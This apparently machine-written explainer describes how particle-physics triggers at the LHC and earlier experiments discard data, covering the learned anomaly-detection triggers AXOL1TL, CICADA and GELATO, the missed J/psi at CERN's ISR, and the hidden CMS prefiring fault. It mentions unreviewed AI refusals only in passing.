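# Machine-learning triggers and filters that permanently discard scientific data: how their errors are found, and what that implies for unreviewed AI refusals

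## Why scientific instruments discard most of their data unseen

A trigger is an automatic system that decides, as data arrive from a scientific instrument, which to record and which to delete. Experiments need one when the instrument produces data faster than anyone can store them. This problem is most extreme at particle colliders and milder at some radio telescopes. The decision can take from nanoseconds to minutes, and no person reviews it before it takes effect. Many triggers apply thresholds that physicists set by hand, such as a minimum energy. A learned trigger also uses a model fitted to data.

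### From 40 million crossings to a few thousand events

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends two beams of protons around a ring in opposite directions. The protons travel in bunches. Inside each detector, a bunch from one beam can pass through a bunch from the other every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. One crossing can contain many collisions. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (2026) reports an average of about 60 at the ATLAS detector in the current run. Physicists therefore define an event as everything the detector records about one crossing, rather than one collision.

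ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, select events in two stages. The first, the Level-1 trigger, uses custom electronics. At CMS it has about 4 microseconds for each decision, during which another 160 crossings can take place. It uses coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron that pass through most material. Level-1 does not yet use the tracker, which follows the paths of individual charged particles. A coming upgrade will add tracks to the CMS Level-1 decision, as *Probing light axion-like particles in vector boson fusion at CMS* (2026) explains.

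Level-1 passes about 100,000 crossings a second, or 1 in 400. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (SMARTHEP Network, 2025) gives this as a rejection rate of 99.75%. The figure of 40 million crossings a second counts time slots, some of which the LHC leaves empty. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) gives an average of about 30 million real crossings a second and a Level-1 output of up to 110,000, or about 1 in 270.

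The remaining events go to the high-level trigger, which is software running on a farm of ordinary processors and can use full-detail data from the whole detector. ATLAS stores about 3,000 events a second in its main physics stream, so this stage keeps roughly 1 in 33 of the events it receives, and the two stages together keep about 1 crossing in 13,000. CMS stores between 2,000 and 20,000 events a second, depending on how much of each event it writes out, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026).

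Buying more disks would not be enough to let the experiments keep everything. *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023) gives a throughput of 6.9 gigabytes a second for 3,300 stored events, or about 2 megabytes each. At that size, 30 million crossings a second would fill some 60 terabytes every second and more than five million terabytes a day. The SMARTHEP Network puts the raw flow before any reduction at around a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) a second. Storage is also only the last bottleneck. The ATLAS detector cannot read out its full data more than 100,000 times a second, so for the other crossings a complete record never leaves the detector's electronics. Computing is a further limit, because somebody has to pay for the processors that run the high-level trigger and for those that reconstruct the stored events afterwards.

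These limits change over time. CMS stored an average of 400 events a second in its first run, which ended in 2013. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024) records that ATLAS raised its target from 1,200 events a second in the second run to 3,000 in the third. The experiments would now keep some collisions that they deleted in 2012. Physicists stay within the limits by selecting events with a menu of criteria, each with its own threshold. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) describes how they adjusted the Level-1 thresholds to the collider's luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it supplies, to hold the output at 100,000 events a second. If a criterion still lets through too many events, they can prescale it, which means keeping only a fixed fraction of the events that satisfy it.

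### Two unequal errors

A trigger's efficiency is the share of wanted cases it keeps. A wrongful rejection is a case it discards but should have kept, and a wrongful acceptance is a case it keeps but should have discarded.

A trigger that misses some wanted events does little harm as long as physicists know its efficiency, the fraction of wanted events it keeps. They can divide the number of recorded events by the efficiency to estimate how many occurred. For example, 900 recorded events at 90% efficiency mean that about 1,000 occurred. But physicists have to determine the efficiency from other information, because the 900 recorded events may look exactly the same whether the trigger dropped 100 others or 9,000. The correction also fails when the efficiency is zero, as it may be for a kind of event that nobody considered when setting the thresholds, because no such events are recorded.

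Because deletion is permanent, wrongly deleting an event is a worse error than wrongly keeping one. Researchers can examine a wrongly kept event later and throw it out, but they can't examine a deleted event or even notice that it existed. A trigger still can't keep every doubtful event, because its output rate is limited and every dull event it keeps uses some of that capacity. When too many dull events get through, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold, which also rejects more of the wanted events.

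Physicists have ways to check what a trigger discards. A zero-bias sample is a set of crossings recorded at random, regardless of the trigger's decision, although a sample small enough to store will hold few examples of anything rare. Injection means putting a synthetic signal into the live data or the hardware to see whether the system finds it. Without checks like these, an experiment has a problem called selective labels, in which the right answer becomes known only for the cases the system accepts. A bank has the same problem because it learns who repays only among the people it lent to. The operator of an AI system that refuses requests has it too if nobody reviews the refusals.

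### Four kinds of loss

Deleting an event outright is the plainest kind of loss, and it is what Level-1 does to 399 crossings in 400.

An experiment can also keep a summary of an event and drop the rest, which CMS calls data scouting. For some events, CMS stores only what the high-level trigger reconstructed, such as the energies and directions of particles, without the underlying detector signals. These events are much smaller, so CMS can keep many more of them, including low-energy ones that the standard selection would reject. But nobody can redo the reconstruction if it was wrong. *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (Simsek, 2026) describes a system under development that would collect selected Level-1 results at the full rate of 40 million crossings a second, so that even crossings Level-1 rejects could leave a coarse record. CMS also uses data parking, which stores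 the full raw event and postpones the reconstruction until computers are free.

Noise removal causes a different kind of loss, because it alters the data instead of discarding them. Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny stretches in space, which brief disturbances often obscure. Software cuts out or subtracts the disturbance, and may also remove part of a real signal. The observatories archive the original data, so an analyst who suspects a mistake can check them.

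The remaining kind is deletion after a delay. A radio observatory may keep its raw measurements until it has turned them into images, and then delete them. An error noticed before the deletion can be fixed with more work, but one noticed afterward may be permanent.

### Early learned triggers

Machine-learning triggers predate the current wave of AI. From 1996, the H1 experiment, which studied electron-proton collisions at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, ran small neural networks in the second level of its trigger. Physicists had trained the networks to separate particular reactions from background, and the networks had about 20 microseconds for each decision.

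CMS introduced a learned model into Level-1 in 2016, in the part of the trigger that handles muons in the detector's endcaps. The model estimates a muon's momentum from how its path bends, using boosted decision trees, which are long series of yes-or-no splits whose results are added together. Running the trees live would have taken too long, so physicists computed the output in advance for each of the roughly one billion possible inputs and stored the answers in a look-up table. The trigger then compares the estimate with an ordinary threshold. If the estimate is too low, the trigger can reject a muon that it should have passed.

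Reprogrammable chips can now run neural networks at Level-1, including those that CMS and ATLAS use to select crossings solely because they are unusual. The SMARTHEP Network warns that it can be hard to tell why a model gave a particular output, and that many models behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data, which may lead to unforeseen failures at the LHC's data volumes. With an energy threshold, a physicist can read the setting and say what kind of event falls below it.

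### The J/psi at the Intersecting Storage Rings

That did not always help. On 11 November 1974 two American groups, Samuel Ting's at Brookhaven and Burton Richter's at the Stanford accelerator laboratory SLAC, announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi. Its mass was 3.1 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy also used for mass), about three times that of a proton. It was a charm quark bound to its antiquark, and its discovery persuaded most remaining doubters that quarks were real. CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR), the first proton-proton collider, had been running since 1971 with more than enough energy to make the particle, but the physicists there had missed it.

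One reason the ISR experiment R103 missed the J/psi was its trigger. The J/psi sometimes decays into an electron and a positron, and R103 looked for such pairs in 1972 and 1973 with large arrays of lead glass on opposite sides of the collision point. Di Lella (2014), a member of the team, recounts in *Experiments at CERN in the decade 1964* that most physicists expected very little to emerge at right angles to the beams. The final design therefore left out the gas counters that would have distinguished electrons from pions, and used a larger area of detector instead. Then pairs of energetic neutral pions arrived in quantities nobody had predicted. This was an important discovery, because it showed that the constituents of protons scatter off one another through the strong force. But the pions set off the trigger, and the spark chambers could record only about ten events a second. According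 to Di Lella, the team could control the rate only by raising the energy threshold. Albrow (2011), another ISR physicist, writes in *Physics in collision* that the new threshold of 1.5 GeV was "just too high" to accept the J/psi.

However, a J/psi at rest gives each electron half of its 3.1 GeV, and 1.55 GeV is slightly above the threshold. A moving J/psi usually divides its energy unequally, so if the threshold applied to each side separately, the lower-energy electron would often have fallen below it. The threshold therefore probably reduced R103's efficiency for the J/psi substantially, but perhaps not to zero. Neither physicist quantifies the loss, and R103 kept no record of the pairs it rejected.

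Tannenbaum, who worked on the successor experiment, R105, gives a different account. R105 did have a gas counter to identify electrons, and could trigger on them from about 1.0 GeV. In *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018), he recalls that the group was already seeing single electrons in the summer of 1974, and spent months looking for partners on the opposite side without finding any. Within weeks of the American announcement, they found the cause, a bug in the software for one arm of the detector that was throwing away good tracks. They already had J/psi events on tape. Their paper, *Observation of J(3.1) production in proton–proton collisions at the CERN ISR*, reported 11 high-mass electron pairs, 9 of which could be the new particle. Albrow also mentions about a dozen events on tape, but considers them "not clear enough and not in time for a discovery",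 and doesn't mention the bug.

Other accounts blame neither the trigger nor the software. Tannenbaum (2016), in *Waiting for the W and the Higgs*, stresses that the winning machines had much higher luminosity. Albrow thinks hardly any theorist would have urged a search for narrow peaks in electron or muon pairs, but Yoh (1997), in *The Discovery of the b Quark at Fermilab in 1977*, maintains that much of the theoretical community expected the particle. Ting told interviewers, in Physics Today's *Recollections of the November Revolution*, that CERN had turned down the proposal for the experiment that found it. The theorist Martinus Veltman tried to settle the matter and gave up, reporting in CERN Courier's *Neutral currents and other horror stories* (2003) that the answer depended on whom one asked.

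Experiments could also miss a particle after recording its events. Yoh describes a 1968 experiment at Brookhaven, led by Leon Lederman, whose data on muon pairs contained a broad bump at 3 GeV. In hindsight it was the J/psi, but the detector measured mass only to within about 1 GeV, so the team could not agree on what the bump was.

Di Lella's first-hand account is good evidence that R103 raised its threshold because of the pions, and the threshold very likely removed J/psi decays. It is much harder to argue that CERN missed the discovery because of the threshold, since R105 triggered at lower energies, recorded the particle and still missed it. The R105 group later corrected a program, went back to the tapes and had their first J/psi events before the end of the year. R103's physicists could not recover the pairs their experiment had rejected, because those pairs were never recorded.

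## The anomaly-detection triggers of CMS and ATLAS

Like R103's energy threshold, the trigger menus of the LHC experiments have the weakness that physicists must decide in advance what a worthwhile event looks like. The CMS Level-1 trigger combines 141 algorithms, each built for a particular kind of event, such as one with an energetic muon or one with several energetic jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons turn into. If the decays of some new particle fell below all the algorithms' thresholds, CMS would delete the data from every one of those decays.

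An anomaly-detection trigger keeps unusual events, whatever makes them unusual. Physicists fit a model to ordinary crossings. The model gives each new event an anomaly score, and the trigger keeps events that score above a chosen threshold. According to Pearkes (2025), CMS began taking data with one such trigger, AXOL1TL, in May 2024 and added another, CICADA, that October. ATLAS followed with GELATO in May 2025.

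### How an autoencoder produces an anomaly score

All three rely on an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses the description of an event, a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, into a much shorter list. The decoder turns the short list back into an approximation of the original, x′₁ to x′ₙ. Training adjusts both halves to make the average squared difference as small as possible:

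error = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²]

The short list can't hold every detail of an event, so the network comes to depend on regularities that most events share. For example, two energetic jets usually fly off back to back, so the direction of one largely fixes the direction of the other and the list need not hold both. When an event breaks such regularities, the decoder reconstructs it badly, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

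CMS trains its models on zero-bias data, and nobody has to label any event as interesting. A few of those crossings could contain an undiscovered particle, but Pearkes lists the assumption that they are too few to influence the fit. The method also assumes that anomalies differ from the bulk of the training data and that they show up in the quantities the network receives. This last assumption limits the method at Level-1, where no tracks are available, so an event that is unusual only in its tracks will get an ordinary score.

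### AXOL1TL and the squared-mean score

AXOL1TL runs in the global trigger, the part of Level-1 that makes the final decision. Other electronics first condense the detector's readings into a short list of objects. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) lists the inputs as ten jets, four muons, four electrons or photons, and the missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can indicate that a particle escaped undetected. Three numbers describe each particle or jet: its momentum at right angles to the beam and two angles.

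The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an event to eight quantities, but for each of them it produces a bell curve, with a mean μ and a width σ, instead of a single value. Training penalizes the reconstruction error and also penalizes any departure from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and width 1. For each quantity that second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

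½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and it grows as μ moves away from 0. Training therefore keeps ordinary events close to zero, and places an event farther out only if this improves its reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Unusual events tend to land far from zero, so the distance can be used in place of the reconstruction error. The version of AXOL1TL that ran in 2024 used only the squared means as its score: μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈².

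This shortcut saves time because it doesn't need the decoder, which is required to calculate the true reconstruction error. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) explains that CMS left the decoder out to meet a limit of 50 nanoseconds. Dropping the terms in σ saves more time, because a logarithm is hard to compute in hardware, while eight squares and a sum are easy. But the score is only an approximation, since the training doesn't guarantee that a strange event lands far from zero.

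CMS has since fitted the decoder into the trigger. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses an extra network to extract features and then scores events by their squared reconstruction error. At the same total rate, it keeps a larger share of most simulated test signals than the fourth version did.

### CICADA's teacher and student

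CICADA works earlier in the chain, in the calorimeter trigger, before the electronics have assembled energy deposits into jets and electrons. The calorimeter surrounds the beam like a cylinder, and unrolling it gives a grid of 18 by 14 regions. CICADA treats the energy in each region as one pixel of a very coarse 252-pixel image, which it scores with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition.

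The picture can contain signals that a list of objects leaves out. Some theories predict showers of many soft particles that do not form a jet, and Gonski and colleagues report that CICADA is especially good at detecting these. AXOL1TL does better when the decay products are compact and resemble those of known particles.

The full CICADA autoencoder has about 300,000 adjustable parameters, too many for the trigger's chips. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, describe solving this with knowledge distillation. The large network, or teacher, computes the reconstruction error for each training picture. A student network with about 10,000 parameters then learns to predict that error, on a logarithmic scale, directly from the picture without reconstructing it, and only the student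 goes into the trigger.

Zero-bias data are a poor training set for the student, because almost all of them score low. CMS therefore also trains it on events known to score high, a technique called outlier exposure. Gerlach and colleagues used top-quark pairs as the outliers in their own tests on public CMS data. One experimental student matched the teacher reasonably well on ordinary crossings but badly on other top-quark events. They suspect that its training set held too few high-scoring examples. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, writes of the CMS triggers that "no signal hypothesis enters at any stage". That is slightly too strong for CICADA, because the choice of outliers can affect which unusual events a student scores correctly. The influence is probably small, though, because the teacher alone determines what counts as anomalous.

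### Fifty to eighty nanoseconds

Both models run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An ordinary processor does a network's arithmetic largely in sequence, but engineers can lay the network out on an FPGA as a circuit that performs thousands of operations at once. A new crossing arrives every 25 nanoseconds, before the circuit has finished with the last one, so the circuit processes more than one crossing at a time, each at a different stage.

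Space on the chip is the main constraint. Engineers shrink the circuit by storing each number in only a few bits, and they apply the same rounding during training so that the network still works with coarse numbers. The software package hls4ml then translates the trained network into a circuit design. AXOL1TL's encoder needed 50 nanoseconds and CICADA's student needs about 81, at most 2% of the 4 microseconds Level-1 has for each decision. There is probably room for more computation, since Gerlach and colleagues estimate that a newer rounding method could cut the student's use of basic logic blocks from about 159,000 to 25,000 and halve its running time, with similar performance.

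The physicists also need software that reproduces each circuit's output. Without it, they could not calculate which simulated events the trigger would have kept, and so could not estimate its efficiency. Gandrakota reports that CMS tuned the circuits until their output matched the software's bit for bit.

### The CMS test crate

Before CMS let AXOL1TL accept any events, it ran the algorithm in a test crate, a copy of the global trigger that receives the same live data but does not affect what CMS records. Running a new decision system this way is called shadow running. It let physicists see how often AXOL1TL would fire during real collisions and whether it stayed stable.

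During shadow running, the crate can't make the detector record anything, so CMS loses the full record of an event that only AXOL1TL would have accepted, unless it happened to keep that event in the random sample. The crate therefore gives a reliable rate but only a small sample of the events that shadow running is meant to study.

After going live, AXOL1TL ran with five thresholds simultaneously, from very loose to very tight. Events above the middle threshold went to data scouting, and those above the tightest were eligible for full reconstruction.

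### What CMS recorded in 2024

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), a note published in August, reports the first year's results. The two algorithms selected more than four billion events. Almost 740 million of these were unique, meaning that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept them. The remaining events, more than 80% of the total, would have passed Level-1 anyway. According to Vami, the unique events account for less than 1% of the Level-1 rate.

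The 740 million figure matters only if the anomaly score is better than random selection at finding interesting events. Level-1 rejects 399 of every 400 crossings, so a trigger that picked crossings at random would also collect almost all unique events.

CMS has evidence from simulations and real data that its anomaly-detection trigger, AXOL1TL, can select events of physical interest. In simulations, adding AXOL1TL at a rate of 1,000 events a second raised the efficiency for one hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson, into four bottom quarks by way of new particles, by 46% relative to the rest of the Level-1 menu. In real data, physicists took events with two muons and calculated the mass of whatever could have produced each pair. They found clear peaks at the masses of the J/psi and the Z boson, although nobody had given the model any information about either particle. The Z, which is rarer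 and about thirty times heavier, stood out more strongly against the zero-bias sample.

The peaks rule out the worst possibility, that the score mostly responds to detector noise. They are weaker evidence that the trigger would catch unknown particles. Z bosons decay into energetic muons, which conventional triggers already catch, and any algorithm that favored energetic muons would enhance the Z too. A plot of the unique events is better evidence, because it shows them at total jet energies below the lowest threshold of the existing triggers.

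Nobody has yet reported a new particle from these data. Gonski and colleagues describe the first analyses as still in development, and the CMS Collaboration stresses that only a statistical study of large samples could establish a new particle. A related search described by Vami gives some indication of what to expect. CMS applied five anomaly-detection methods to stored events from 2016 to 2018. When physicists added artificial signals to simulated data, every method beat a generic search that ignored the internal structure of jets, but none did as well as a search designed for the signal in question. In the real data, no method found an excess above three standard deviations.

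CMS allots each version of the trigger a number of events per second and sets the threshold at the score that produces that rate, so a given score has no fixed meaning. The collaboration says these rate-controlled thresholds make it feasible to run such models in a live detector. Scores drift when the number of collisions per crossing or the detector's response changes, and a model trained under last year's conditions may give high anomaly scores to this year's ordinary events. The remedy is continuous monitoring and periodic retraining.

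### GELATO's staged start at ATLAS

GELATO (Generic Event-Level Anomalous Trigger Option) has one model in each stage of the ATLAS trigger. The Level-1 model is a variational autoencoder much like AXOL1TL. Only its encoder runs live, taking 25 nanoseconds, and its score uses all the terms of the KL divergence, including those in σ. During training, a second network learns to distinguish real events from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct events more accurately. Events that pass Level-1 go to the high-level trigger, where a standard autoencoder running on ordinary processors computes a full reconstruction error.

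*GELATO* (Sugizaki, 2025) describes how the Level-1 model was trained. The training data came from a special 2024 ATLAS data set that over-represents energetic events by known factors, so physicists can weight them back to their true proportions. They trained the model only on events in this set that the Level-1 triggers of that year had not selected, so its baseline for normal events is, in effect, the data ATLAS discards.

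ATLAS brought the system in gradually during 2025:

| Period | Level-1 model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| April to early May | Decisions monitored but not used | Off |
| Mid-May | Accepting about 1 event a second | Off; events passed straight through |
| Mid-June | Feeding events to the high-level model | Accepting about 1 event every 10 seconds |

During the first of these periods the physicists checked that GELATO's rate rose and fell with the luminosity, as the rates of ordinary muon and jet triggers did. The pass-through in May gave them real events to inspect at a rate of one a second, so even a badly broken model would have taken up only about one in 3,000 of the events ATLAS stores. In June they measured how much of the processor farm the high-level model used and found it was between 0.5% and 1%. Cohen had outlined somewhat higher rates for the June step in *GELATO*, 10 events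 a second at Level-1 and 1 at the high-level trigger, so ATLAS seems to have moved more cautiously than planned.

GELATO reached full operation in 2026. Addepalli (2026), in *R&D Monte Carlo Sample Request towards a GELATO Analysis*, told ATLAS colleagues on June 17 that the trigger was running at its target rates. The targets are 500 additional events a second at Level-1 and 10 at the high-level trigger. Addepalli lists 360 events a second for the main physics stream, presumably a Level-1 figure because it is far above the high-level target. Giacalone's review, from a conference in May 2026, gives GELATO's rates as 1 and 0.1 events a second, but it relies on an ATLAS note from October 2025.

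Alongside the main stream, ATLAS keeps a few events a second that pass looser thresholds, so that physicists can study events just below the cut. They had no physics result by June, and Addepalli was asking for simulated events to design the analysis.

ATLAS has also been trying other models. *NomAD* (Conway, 2026) presents results from 2026 data for a trigger that scores only muons. Its designers first train a variational autoencoder and then replace it with decision trees that approximate its scores, much as CICADA's student model approximates its teacher.

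### Why these triggers cannot delete what others keep

Level-1 accepts an event if at least one of its algorithms does (a logical OR), which limits the damage an anomaly-detection trigger can do. *DECADE* (Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. If the existing algorithms together accept a set of events V and a new algorithm accepts a set Y, the enlarged trigger accepts everything in V or Y, which always includes all of V. The rate of unique events the new algorithm adds is the enlarged trigger's rate minus the old trigger's rate, and it can never be negative.

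If the model gives a high score to a dull event, CMS wastes some storage. An interesting event that gets a low score is still as likely to be kept as it was before the model existed. Physicists may well regret losing such an event, but the model did not cause the loss. Other learned triggers carry more risk. For example, the CMS model for muon momentum can lose a good muon if its estimate is too low. LHCb's software trigger, which keeps reconstructed results and drops the raw data, can also lose data outright.

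This protection can fail in a few ways. All the algorithms share Level-1's limited output, so an anomaly-detection trigger that used too much of it would force physicists to raise other thresholds and indirectly lose events. This is a minor worry while the trigger uses under 1% of the rate.

When GELATO's Level-1 model is the only algorithm to accept an event, the event normally also has to pass GELATO's model in the high-level trigger. The high-level model can therefore discard an event that the Level-1 model accepted, but not one that reaches storage by another route.

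The largest exception would arise in the future, if learned triggers replaced conventional ones instead of adding to the menu. The OR would then no longer protect physicists, because a learned trigger could delete events that the old one would have kept. Gonski and colleagues think it increasingly plausible that machine learning will become the default for many triggers in later collider runs, though they expect simple thresholds to remain the better choice in some cases. They warn that systems based entirely on machine learning will need very careful design and verification, because their decisions may be irreversible.

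### How model-agnostic the triggers are

Physicists often call these triggers model-agnostic, meaning that they don't depend on any particular theory of new physics. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because CMS trained AXOL1TL on real crossings without showing it any simulated new particles. But such a trigger is still more sensitive to some signals than to others. In ATLAS's simulations, GELATO's Level-1 model kept between 5% and 70% of the events, depending on the hypothetical signal, and its high-level model then kept between 3% and 30% of those.

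The CMS Collaboration acknowledges a measured bias in both of its algorithms toward events with many objects, high total jet energy and large missing energy, and says that the existing triggers already collect most of these events. According to Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, the bias arises because ordinary collisions become rapidly rarer as momentum rises. Energetic events are therefore scarce in the training data, and the model scores them as anomalous for that reason alone.

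This must account for much of the overlap with conventional triggers. Over all of 2024, fewer than one in five of the events that AXOL1TL and CICADA selected were unique, although Gandrakota had reported early on that AXOL1TL's events tended to be "orthogonal" to those of the regular menu. The share at ATLAS may be lower still, since Cohen reports that GELATO's Level-1 model selects a total of 9,500 events a second at a setting meant to yield 1,000 unique ones.

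Human expectations also bias these triggers in less obvious ways. The CMS Collaboration names the choice of training data, input quantities and network design as sources of bias. The choice of test signals is probably another. Physicists compare versions of a model by how well they pick out simulated particles that theorists have already proposed. A version that did poorly on these tests would be unlikely to be deployed, even if it excelled at finding something nobody had thought of.

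DECADE, proposed by Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, would remove the bias toward high momentum by changing the threshold while keeping the same anomaly model. Let y be an event's anomaly score and x the quantities that conventional triggers cut on, such as the momentum of the leading jet. A standard anomaly trigger keeps the event if y exceeds a fixed value. DECADE estimates, for every x, the score Y(x) that only a small fraction q of ordinary events with that x exceed, and keeps the event if y is greater than Y(x). An event whose leading jet has a momentum of 40 GeV is then compared only with events that have similar x. If the estimate is right, the trigger accepts the same fraction q of ordinary events at every momentum.

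The test of the correction used simulated ATLAS collisions and a simplified menu of one jet trigger and one photon trigger, with the number of unique events fixed at 1,350 a second. Without the correction, the anomaly trigger had to accept 1,620 events a second to reach that number, so 83% were unique. With it, 1,420 were enough, so 95% were unique. The efficiency for pairs of photons with low combined mass improved greatly in regions where the conventional triggers kept few or none. It fell slightly for events with several jets and high total energy. The correction takes an estimated 8 nanoseconds on a chip and can run in parallel with the main model.

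The study's starting figure of 83% is far above the comparable share in a real detector, which is below 20%, because two conventional triggers offer much less to overlap with than 141 do. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis present the study only as a proof of principle, and they used cleaner measurements than a Level-1 trigger would have. CMS has used a similar correction in its search of stored data, letting the threshold vary with mass so that heavy events would not stand out merely for being rare.

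Even a perfect version of DECADE would not make a trigger neutral, because it equalizes the acceptance of ordinary events only with respect to quantities that people choose. The case for giving low-momentum events a larger share of the accepted events also rests on a judgment that new particles may be found there. That judgment seems reasonable, given how thoroughly physicists have searched at high energies.

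### Triggers that adjust their own thresholds

A fixed threshold also causes problems within hours, because the beams lose protons as they circulate and each crossing then contains fewer collisions and less energy. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues studied this effect in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026), using simulations and public CMS data from 2016. They fixed thresholds that accepted 100,000 crossings a second at the start of a run. The rates then fell steadily for both a conventional trigger on total jet energy and an autoencoder, as did the efficiency for simulated signals. The autoencoder's rate fell even though its inputs included an estimate of the number of collisions in the crossing.

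The proposed solution is a feedback loop like a thermostat's. After each batch of events, a controller compares the actual rate with the target and moves the threshold in proportion to the difference, with a smaller correction for how fast the difference is changing. In simulation, this held the rate steady and recorded up to about 70% more signal events over a full run than a fixed threshold. The gain over real operations would probably be smaller, since CMS already adjusts its thresholds to the luminosity.

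With several triggers to control, a target for the total rate is not enough, because many combinations of thresholds would meet it. Emami and colleagues therefore have the controller minimize a cost. In one version the cost is

|rate − target| / 4 kHz + (1 − signal efficiency) / 0.05

so that missing the target by 4,000 events a second counts the same as losing 5 percentage points of efficiency. The efficiency comes from a library of simulated signals. This brings the known theories back in, because a controller that earns its reward from top quarks and hypothetical Higgs decays has no reason to reserve capacity for surprises. Emami and colleagues also test a cost that guarantees the anomaly trigger a share of the bandwidth, and they suggest running new learned triggers in parallel with proven ones while their behavior is still uncertain.

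The OR ensures that an anomaly-detection trigger with a fixed budget can't discard events that a jet trigger keeps. A controller of this kind would weaken that protection, because it could raise the jet threshold to give the anomaly trigger more bandwidth. The experiment could then lose events that the jet trigger would have kept, and no person would review the change before it took effect.

A feedback loop that adjusts the threshold to keep the rate steady could also hide faults. A sudden change in rate is one of the clearest signs of a trigger fault, and it was the first thing ATLAS watched when it switched GELATO on. Suppose a faulty part of the calorimeter made thousands of dull events look strange. With a fixed threshold, the rate would jump and somebody would investigate. A feedback loop would raise the threshold until the rate looked normal again, and the trigger would keep filling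 its allotted rate with dull events while rejecting good ones. Physicists would have to watch the threshold as closely as they now watch the rate.

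## The CMS timing fault of 2016 and 2017, which standard checks could not see

A fault can also stay hidden in a trigger that has no feedback loop and no learned model. During 2016 and 2017, the CMS Level-1 trigger lost a growing share of events with energetic particles close to the beam because the timing of one part of the detector had drifted. CMS recognized the problem only in early 2018. The fault had made the trigger discard the events that would have revealed it, and a faulty learned model could do the same.

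### From damaged crystals to lost events

The fault began in the electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures the energy of electrons and photons with 75,848 lead tungstate crystals. A particle that hits a crystal produces a flash of light, which a photodetector turns into an electrical pulse. The pulse takes about 250 nanoseconds to die away, ten times the interval between crossings, so the electronics must identify which crossing produced it. They sample the pulse's height every 25 nanoseconds, multiply five successive samples by fixed weights and add the results. They then assign the energy to the crossing at which this sum peaks.

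The weights are right only for pulses of a certain shape. *ECAL Trigger performance in Run 2 and improvements for Run 3* (Valsecchi, 2019) reports that CMS had calculated them from test-beam data taken in 2003 with undamaged crystals, and used one set for the calorimeter's whole barrel and another for its endcaps. Radiation from the collisions gradually clouds the crystals and changes the shape of their pulses. The damage is greatest in the crystals nearest the beam, whose response to a test laser had fallen by up to 96% by the end of 2018, according to *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023).

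From 2017 onward, CMS corrected the trigger for the lost light twice a week, but it corrected the timing only offline, in data it had already stored. *Optimizing the Performance of the CMS ECAL Trigger*, a talk by Tishelman-Charny (2019), shows with measurements from 2017 that the timing error kept growing in the trigger. The weights had gone out of date, much as an anomaly-detection model does when the detector changes. The error was worst between about 6 and 9 degrees from the beam, where the trigger assigned an increasing fraction of the energy deposits to the crossing before the one that had produced them.

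An appendix to *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) describes how the misplaced energy could make Level-1 accept the crossing before the one with the interesting collision. Physicists call this prefiring, and they number the earlier crossing −1 and the interesting one 0. Level-1 accepted crossing −1 if the misplaced energy was above the threshold for an electron. It could also accept that crossing because of apparent missing energy, since nothing on the other side balanced the misplaced deposit. Crossing −1 usually contained only ordinary collisions.

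Prefiring lost data because of CMS's trigger rules, which keep the detector's buffers from overflowing. One rule allows at most one accept in any three consecutive crossings, and another allows at most two in any 25. After accepting crossing −1, Level-1 therefore had to reject crossing 0, however interesting it was. The high-level trigger then examined the full data from crossing −1, usually found nothing worth keeping and deleted them, so neither crossing reached storage. Without the rules, Level-1 could have accepted crossing 0 as well, and prefiring would have wasted only a little capacity.

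### How tag-and-probe measures efficiency

CMS regularly measures the efficiency of its triggers, mostly with a method called tag-and-probe, which uses particles that come in pairs. For example, a Z boson sometimes decays into two muons, so physicists search the recorded data for two muons whose combined mass is close to the Z's 91 GeV. *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021) uses pairs between 81 and 101 GeV, a range with almost no background.

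They then check whether one of the muons, the tag, satisfied a single-muon trigger. If it did, the tag was enough for Level-1 to accept the event, whether or not the trigger recognized the other muon, the probe. The probes are therefore a fair sample of muons, including ones that the trigger failed to recognize. The efficiency is the fraction of probes that the trigger recognized. For the Level-1 muon trigger between 2016 and 2018, it was about 93% to 95% under the strictest quality requirement.

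The method can even count events that the trigger missed entirely. *Luminosity determination using Z boson production at the CMS experiment* (2023) gives the equations, which are simple if one leaves out background and some small corrections. Suppose N pairs of muons hit the detector, and the trigger recognizes each muon with probability ε, independently of the other. The number of events in which it recognizes both muons, N₂, and the number in which it recognizes exactly one, N₁, are

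N₂ = ε² × N

N₁ = 2 × ε × (1 − ε) × N

Physicists can count N₁ and N₂ in the recorded data and solve for the two unknowns:

ε = 2N₂ / (N₁ + 2N₂)

N = (N₁ + 2N₂)² / (4N₂)

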